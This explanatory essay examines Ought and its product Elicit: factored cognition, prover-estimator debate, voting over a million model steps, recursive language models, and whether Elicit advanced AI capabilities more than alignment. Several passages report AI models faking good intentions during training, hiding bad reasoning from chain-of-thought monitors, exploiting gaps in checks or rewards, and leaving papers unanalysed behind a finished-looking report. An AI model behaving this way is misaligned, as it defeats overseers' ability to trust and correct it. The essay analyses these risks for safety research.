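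In 2025 a team that included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute proposed prover-estimator debate as a partial remedy. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and bets on whether its probability is too high or too low. A prover that has hidden a flaw without knowing where it is can only guess, so it gains almost nothing by lying, and the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. The team proved that this can work when both systems have similar computing power.

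The proof that honest provers can win assumes stability, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A claim with many independent pieces of evidence can be stable, but a proof that needs every step to hold usually can't. If an argument isn't stable, the protocol still discourages lying but may fail to reward a true answer. Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment but said that the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020 and should not much change views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that split up reasoning. The team left open how often real questions have stable arguments and had not yet designed a way to train models with the protocol.

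### A million steps without an error

Language models have since let researchers test splitting on a larger scale than Ought could with volunteers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models working on the whole puzzle at once could solve it with five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

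Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system kept sampling answers until one was ahead of all the others by $k$ votes. If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

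$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

The model made an error on roughly one move in a thousand. At that rate, a run of a million moves without voting would almost certainly fail. With $k = 3$, the error rate per move falls to about one in a billion if errors are independent, and the whole run should succeed about 99.9% of the time. The actual run had no errors. The system also threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were signs of confusion, and mistakes caused by confusion tended to fall on the same moves. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

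This removes the general worry that errors must pile up in long chains. The lead that the vote requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But voting helps only if the right answer at each step is the most likely one. With $p = 0.4$ and $k = 3$, the formula gives a 0.23 chance of choosing the right answer, so the vote does worse than a single answer. Where a quote had misled Ought's film-review judges, adding more judges would have made the vote more likely to settle on the wrong verdict.

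People also decided how to split up the task. Meyerson and colleagues assumed that the steps were "given a priori", put the strategy into every prompt, and called the automatic discovery of good decompositions an open question. They noted that models usually suggest the same strategy when not given one. But Wentworth's doubts were about problems that, unlike the Towers of Hanoi, have no well-known method of solution.

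### Who does the splitting

An older experiment shows how much this can matter. EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems. The model solved 66% of the simplest problems when it was given worked examples that showed each intermediate step, and 15% when it had to answer directly. On problems with three levels of nesting, it solved 17% with those examples and under 2% when it answered directly. EleutherAI then tried multiple-choice word problems, in which the model had to work out which calculations to do. Its accuracy stayed between 21% and 22%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The word problems were also noisier and each step was harder, so finding the right steps was only part of the difficulty.

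Newer models can do some of the splitting themselves. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, stored a long text as a variable in a Python program and told the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model then wrote code to inspect the text, cut it up and send pieces to further model calls. It could look at the results and split the text differently, whereas Ought's workers could rarely try a different split once they had passed on their piece.

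In one of their tests, the answer depended on comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the whole list, although the list fitted easily into its input. The recursive system scored 58.0 with one layer of calls and 76.0 with up to three. The improvement with depth seems to fit factored cognition's prediction, but a version that could write code without making further calls scored 43.9, so more than half of the gain came from programming. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, did worse with more layers. It scored 23.1 with one and 21.1 with three, and on a related test it fell from 48.0 to 32.0. Zhang and colleagues blamed coding mistakes that carried over into the extra calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a replication with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also found that deeper recursion could lead to redundant calls, badly formatted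 output and much higher costs.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's own way of splitting problems with one that people had suggested. They used LongCoT-mini, a set of hard reasoning problems made of subproblems that depend on each other, and gave some runs hints on how to decompose them. The figures are the percentages of problems that GPT-5.2 solved:

| Subject | Undivided | Model chose the split | Split with human hints |
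|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All problems | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In logic and chess, the model needed little help, though some of its gains probably came from being able to run code. In mathematics and computer science, it did much worse when it split the problems itself than when it did not split them, and with the hints it did better than without splitting. The problems could therefore be divided usefully, but the model did not reliably work out how. Similarly, players in the relay game made progress once someone had identified a self-contained task.

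Models may be able to learn how to split tasks well. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively on unrelated tasks, and the small model's scores as a recursive system rose by a median of 28%. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter form of recursion, in which the model opens a separate context for a subproblem and returns only the answer. This is closer to what Ought had in mind and to the arrangement Byrnes doubted.

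For a critic like Wentworth, the mathematics and computer science scores matter most, because those problems are the closest to the textbook exercise that Stuhlmüller expected to be hard. The scores are for one model and one set of instructions, and a later model might do better unaided. But LongCoT-mini has an answer key, and people built its problems out of parts. An open research question has neither advantage, so a person or model splitting it up has much less guidance.

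## Did Elicit advance AI capabilities more than alignment?

In April 2022 Ought wrote on LessWrong that supervising the reasoning process would improve "reasoning capabilities in the short run" and benefit alignment later. Making AI more capable was therefore part of the plan. Ought hoped to steer the gains towards research, forecasting and planning, and away from persuasion and military robotics. The risk was that people could use a better research tool immediately, while much of the benefit to alignment depended on other developers adopting Ought's approach.

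### How much could Elicit have sped up AI?

Elicit could have helped machine learning researchers work faster, taught other developers how to chain model calls together, or increased commercial demand for language models.

Elicit had too few users in 2022 to have helped researchers much. In April, about 1,500 people used it, only about 150 of them on more than five days. By August, according to Byun, 45,000 people had tried it and about 10,000 used it each month. Users said it saved them one or two hours a week. If all 10,000 saved that much, they saved 10,000 to 20,000 hours a week, the working time of 250 to 500 full-time researchers. If, for illustration, one user in twenty worked on machine learning, the field would have gained the equivalent of 12 to 25 people, and probably fewer, since many users came back only occasionally. Elicit also worked best on questions about the effect of one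 thing on another, which are more typical of medicine and social science than of machine learning.

The case that Ought spread useful techniques is stronger, because Ought started early. It was among the first to fine-tune GPT-3, and it built an engine that ran the ten or so linked subtasks of a literature review. It also made ICE, a program that displays the model calls in a long chain so that developers can find the faulty one. Byun said in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Elicit's founders, that ICE was probably the first such tool for language models. Anyone building AI agents can use a tool like that, whether or not they care about safety.

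But others would probably have found the same techniques soon anyway. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) noted that chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release. People at OpenAI had discussed the idea before they trained GPT-3. Different developers also independently explored tools for linking model calls, such as LangChain and AutoGPT. Christiano sat on Ought's board, but he was making a general point rather than defending Ought.

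As for commercial demand, Elicit had reported a million dollars in revenue after four months by its 2024 interview with Latent Space. It raised $22 million in February 2025, on top of the $9 million it had when it left Ought. The $31 million total is about 3% of a billion, while Christiano was already describing investments of billions of dollars in larger language models in 2023.

None of these effects looks large, but Elicit could still have advanced capabilities more than alignment if its contribution to alignment was even smaller.

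### Who found it useful

A reader of a 2021 review of AI safety charities was confused about what Ought's work had to do with alignment. The reader knew Ought had won strong endorsements for testing factored cognition, but thought Elicit, though "really cool", did not seem very related.

Stuhlmüller replied that Elicit tested whether factored cognition could keep up with end-to-end training, and that it also contributed to differential progress by helping with work such as technology policy. To support this, he quoted the researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that people will be better prepared for each new generation of models if they get as much help as they can from the previous one on hard-to-measure questions.

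A user who commented on Ought's April 2022 post complained that Elicit did not seem to cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where much of the writing on alignment appears. The user found it "far more useful for general ML/capabilities stuff than alignment" and mostly gave up on alignment searches after a few turned up nothing. This is one person's experience, but Elicit drew on a database of academic papers, so other people looking for forum posts would have had the same problem. Ought reported that at least 8% of users had ties to effective altruism or the rationality community, where many alignment researchers come from, but that figure doesn't show how many of them used Elicit for alignment research.

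### Stuhlmüller's argument that Elicit lowers risk on balance

On the Effective Altruism Forum, another commenter worried that Elicit would make companies, armies and governments more competent without making them more careful or altruistic. Stuhlmüller answered that he wanted less careful people to use Elicit, because it would help them notice unintended consequences. He said Ought would favour more altruistic people when deciding whom to work with and who gets access, and would monitor use to prevent misuse.

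He argued that Elicit would reduce existential risk overall, even if it contributed something to capabilities, because it would lead to more and better thinking about how to reduce the risk and would shift machine learning towards systems that are easier to align. In his view, people who feared a large effect on capabilities were assuming that Elicit was extremely useful, in which case it should be extremely useful for safety research too. He also thought it would be surprising if Elicit helped capabilities much compared with tools and organisations aimed at advancing them.

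The first part of this argument shows less than it seems to. Let $u$ be how useful Elicit is, $s$ the reduction in risk for each unit of usefulness, and $c$ the added risk. Then

$$\text{net benefit} = (s - c)\,u$$

Making Elicit more useful increases its effects on both AI capabilities and alignment, but doesn't determine which is larger. If the effect on capabilities is larger, a better Elicit does more net harm. The comparison with organisations that pursue capabilities suggests that the harm is small, but not that the benefit is larger.

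Stuhlmüller said Ought would shift the balance by concentrating on safety research, especially conceptual work, but admitted that "we're not doing this very well today". The commenter remained uneasy, because important actors rarely care enough about such risks, even ones as predictable as pandemics. Stuhlmüller replied that this was only Ought's current guess and that Ought would change its plans if the harms turned out to outweigh the benefits.

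In the August 2022 session, Lorenzo Buonanno asked whether speeding up technology was good in general, and whether Ought thought Elicit would meaningfully speed up research on AI capabilities. He said the answer would heavily influence his own decisions. Neither the session's thread nor the forum's page of *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies* shows an answer. The argument from April partly addresses these questions, but not whether faster science in general is desirable.

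### Can the parts be trusted?

Yonatan Cale opened the same session by asking, "why do you think this won't kill us all?" Ought wanted to build AI that could plan its way through complicated, vague problems, and Cale said this was exactly what people feared.

Stuhlmüller replied that the danger was AI that could plan well but that people could not direct towards their goals. He cited another argument by Cotra, which assumes that developers optimise a whole system on one feedback signal, usually human ratings. Developers cannot use such a signal to tell a system with good intentions from one that fakes them during training. Ought's answer was to build systems from parts that developers do not train together. Each part could be a smaller model with a clear job, and people could check that it did that job. They could then trust the whole because they understood how it worked, not only because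 it had performed well so far. Stuhlmüller thought that even partly reducing end-to-end training would help.

Cale objected that the parts might themselves be misaligned. He asked why, if small size or human feedback were enough to make a part safe, the same methods wouldn't work on the whole system. Stuhlmüller said that a small model was less likely to be scheming without anyone noticing, and that its inner workings were easier to study. A narrow task also made it easier to collect relevant feedback and to search for failures. These are good reasons to expect parts to be safer than one large model, though they don't guarantee that any part is safe.

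Cale also worried that the parts might together become very effective at something people did not intend. Checking each part does not rule this out, since reliable parts can carry out a bad plan. In 2022 Ought's developers wrote most of the plan themselves and could inspect it. Elicit only gave advice, but they could not rely on that for safety. As Stuhlmüller said, for a sufficiently general AI there is not much difference between giving advice and acting.

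When Cale asked about misuse, Stuhlmüller said it was a concern but easier to deal with than alignment, because Ought could monitor and restrict how people used Elicit. Cale asked whether Ought would reconsider the product if it couldn't do that. Nobody in the thread answered this question either.

### Lifland's estimate

Eli Lifland, who had worked at Ought, tried to put numbers on its plan in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), an overview he wrote with Thomas Larsen. He was fairly optimistic about using AI to help alignment researchers. He was less optimistic about promoting process-based systems, because three things would all have to go right. He gave each a probability, assuming that the ones before it had come true. AGI here means AI that can do most of what people can do:

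| Condition | Lifland's estimate | If each is tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Process-based systems can compete with end-to-end training for AGI | 10% | 30% |
| They are also substantially more aligned | 3% | 9% |
| Ought builds AGI or strongly influences whoever does | 1% | 3% |
| All three | 0.003% | 0.081% |

Tripling each of the three estimates makes the final figure 27 times larger. Lifland called his numbers "off the cuff", and errors of that size are easy to make with probabilities this low. But even the higher result is below one in a thousand, so his conclusion that the plan was unlikely to work doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

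A tiny chance could still be worth paying for. Lifland valued the 0.003% chance at between $17 million and $167 million, using a proposed price for reducing existential risk and assuming a 50% risk from AI. Tripling each of the three estimates would raise the value to between $459 million and about $4.5 billion, so the calculation is a poor guide to how much to spend. The calculation also leaves out partial successes, such as another company making its systems somewhat safer after seeing Elicit, and any harm from advancing capabilities.

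His probability for the first condition reflected doubts about whether HCH could work at all. He gave the second a low probability because process-based systems would have to be enough safer to prevent a catastrophe, without being less capable.

Lifland thought that Ought advertised Elicit too broadly, because he was unsure whether speeding up all of science was good. He was excited about a version for alignment researchers, and perhaps for others working on the long-term future, and he had heard that one "may be in the works". Elicit does not seem to have released one. It announced no such version on its blog between September 2023 and November 2026, and the industries it lists in 2026 are pharmaceuticals, academia, medical technology and consumer goods. Alignment researchers can use the general product, but Lifland's doubts were about that product.

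### How process and outcome training have fared

In April 2022 Ought thought it was "up in the air" whether the most powerful systems would be mainly process-based or outcome-based. A year and a half later, Elicit was betting that process-based systems would dominate. Its staff hoped to show users that they could demand transparency, which would pressure companies and then the laboratories that train the models.

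Most training of reasoning models has instead rewarded correct answers, whatever steps the model took to reach them. These models write out long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 pioneered the use of reinforcement learning to improve such reasoning, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 followed, as *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, explains. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reasoning models as products of large amounts of this training with verifiable rewards, which a program can compute by checking the answer. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, describe the usual target as "one-hot correctness", meaning that an answer is either right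 or wrong.

Stuhlmüller accepted in the 2026 interview that the leading models are "outcome trained". He thought laboratories also graded final reports against detailed criteria, but guessed that they did little to evaluate how the reports were produced. Elicit's *Against RL*, published in January 2025, had argued that reinforcement learning might improve models for now but could not produce safe intelligence in the long term. Developers kept using reinforcement learning, and on the evidence so far, the 10% chance Lifland gave process-based systems of competing was not too pessimistic.

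There is now also a safety argument against training models on their reasoning. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the interview, pointed out that many plans for overseeing advanced AI depend on reading a model's chain of thought. If developers penalise bad thoughts, the model may learn to hide them and behave just as badly. This is a much bigger problem for process supervision as a training method than for checking a model's steps without training on the result.

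Stuhlmüller thought checking was still necessary. He described asking Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he asked how many papers they had analysed, models replied that they had not done all 100. This was an informal test by someone selling an alternative, but it shows how a finished report can hide missing work. He also argued that people can learn a lot from what a model does with its tools, even if they don't trust its written reasoning. For instance, if it never opened a paper's methodology section, they should doubt its assessment of the methods.

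### Is visible reasoning worth the cost?

Christiano's 2023 post offers a defence of work like Elicit's that does not depend on the work having little effect on capabilities. He was discussing language model agents, programs that use a model repeatedly to pursue a goal. He thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI because people can understand the individual tasks and the messages passed between them. Better agents would also let people reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which he considered less likely to deceive their developers.

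He had a second argument, about timing. If companies spent billions on larger models but little on agents, someone could later make AI much more powerful with a small investment. Improving agents early would use up some of those easy gains. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day now in this way would slow it by half a day later, though he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days was reasonable. He also guessed that a day of safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. On those figures, the gain and loss cancel out:

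$$-1 + (0.5 \times 2) = 0$$

Any safety advantage of agents would then tip the balance in their favour. But if the later slowdown were only 0.2 days, the result would be $-0.6$, which the safety advantage would have to offset.

Christiano tentatively guessed that better agents were good overall, but he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding them up as a way to improve safety, because capabilities researchers would make the same improvements anyway. If others would soon have built these systems without Ought, it deserves little blame for the added capabilities or credit for the added safety.

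The argument has also weakened since 2023. Christiano expected that agents might become as useful as people before models showed any serious tendency to game their rewards, partly because each step would be one people approved of. One commenter instead expected developers to use more end-to-end reinforcement learning, and they did so with reasoning models. An agent's steps may still be readable, but developers have increasingly trained the underlying model based on whether it gets the right result.

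### What Elicit has become

Elicit now sells much of its work to drug companies. *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an extract from an Elicit investor update, reports that by April 2026 the company had agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest. Labenz later put the number at seven of the top 20 life sciences companies. The best fit so far has been health economics, which combines trial results, health records and economic models to estimate whether a drug is worth its price. Academics are still the largest group of users.

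The investor update partly supports the staff's 2022 guess that a for-profit would find it harder to balance product and research. Elicit "can't start with problems that don't have good revenue potential", and help with questions whose answers nobody can check is harder to sell because companies prefer measurable results. Elicit admits in the update that health economics is not the most central field for managing the arrival of advanced AI. It also describes the work as "significantly about persuasion", since drug companies have to convince authorities to pay. In 2022 Ought had hoped to make AI more useful for reasoning than for persuasion. Elicit suggests helping regulators as well, so that both sides have to argue to a higher standard.

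However, Elicit kept its process visible after becoming a company, because some customers pay for that. Its agent writes a short program in a special language, and the system then runs every step. For example, a program might screen thousands of papers and extract the same data from each. Byun said this ensures that document 9,999 gets the same treatment as document 5. Stuhlmüller thought that Anthropic had recently added a similar feature, which suggests demand for such systems but not that Elicit influenced Anthropic.

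The safety case has changed since 2022, when Stuhlmüller relied on small models doing narrow tasks within a plan that people could inspect. In 2026 a leading model trained on outcomes can write the plan itself, as a program. Running that program as written prevents the model from skipping papers, but the model may still have chosen the wrong steps.

Elicit's current research could also affect capabilities more directly than its literature searches did. The company is looking for ways to make hard-to-check tasks easy to check. This would help people catch mistakes, but reinforcement learning also works best on tasks that are easy to check. Stuhlmüller said Elicit was not training its own general model and mainly wanted to check the work of existing ones. He thought it would be much harder to turn such checks into a training signal, because a model would learn to exploit any gaps in them. If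 Elicit finds checks that models can't exploit in this way, other companies could use them to train more capable models.
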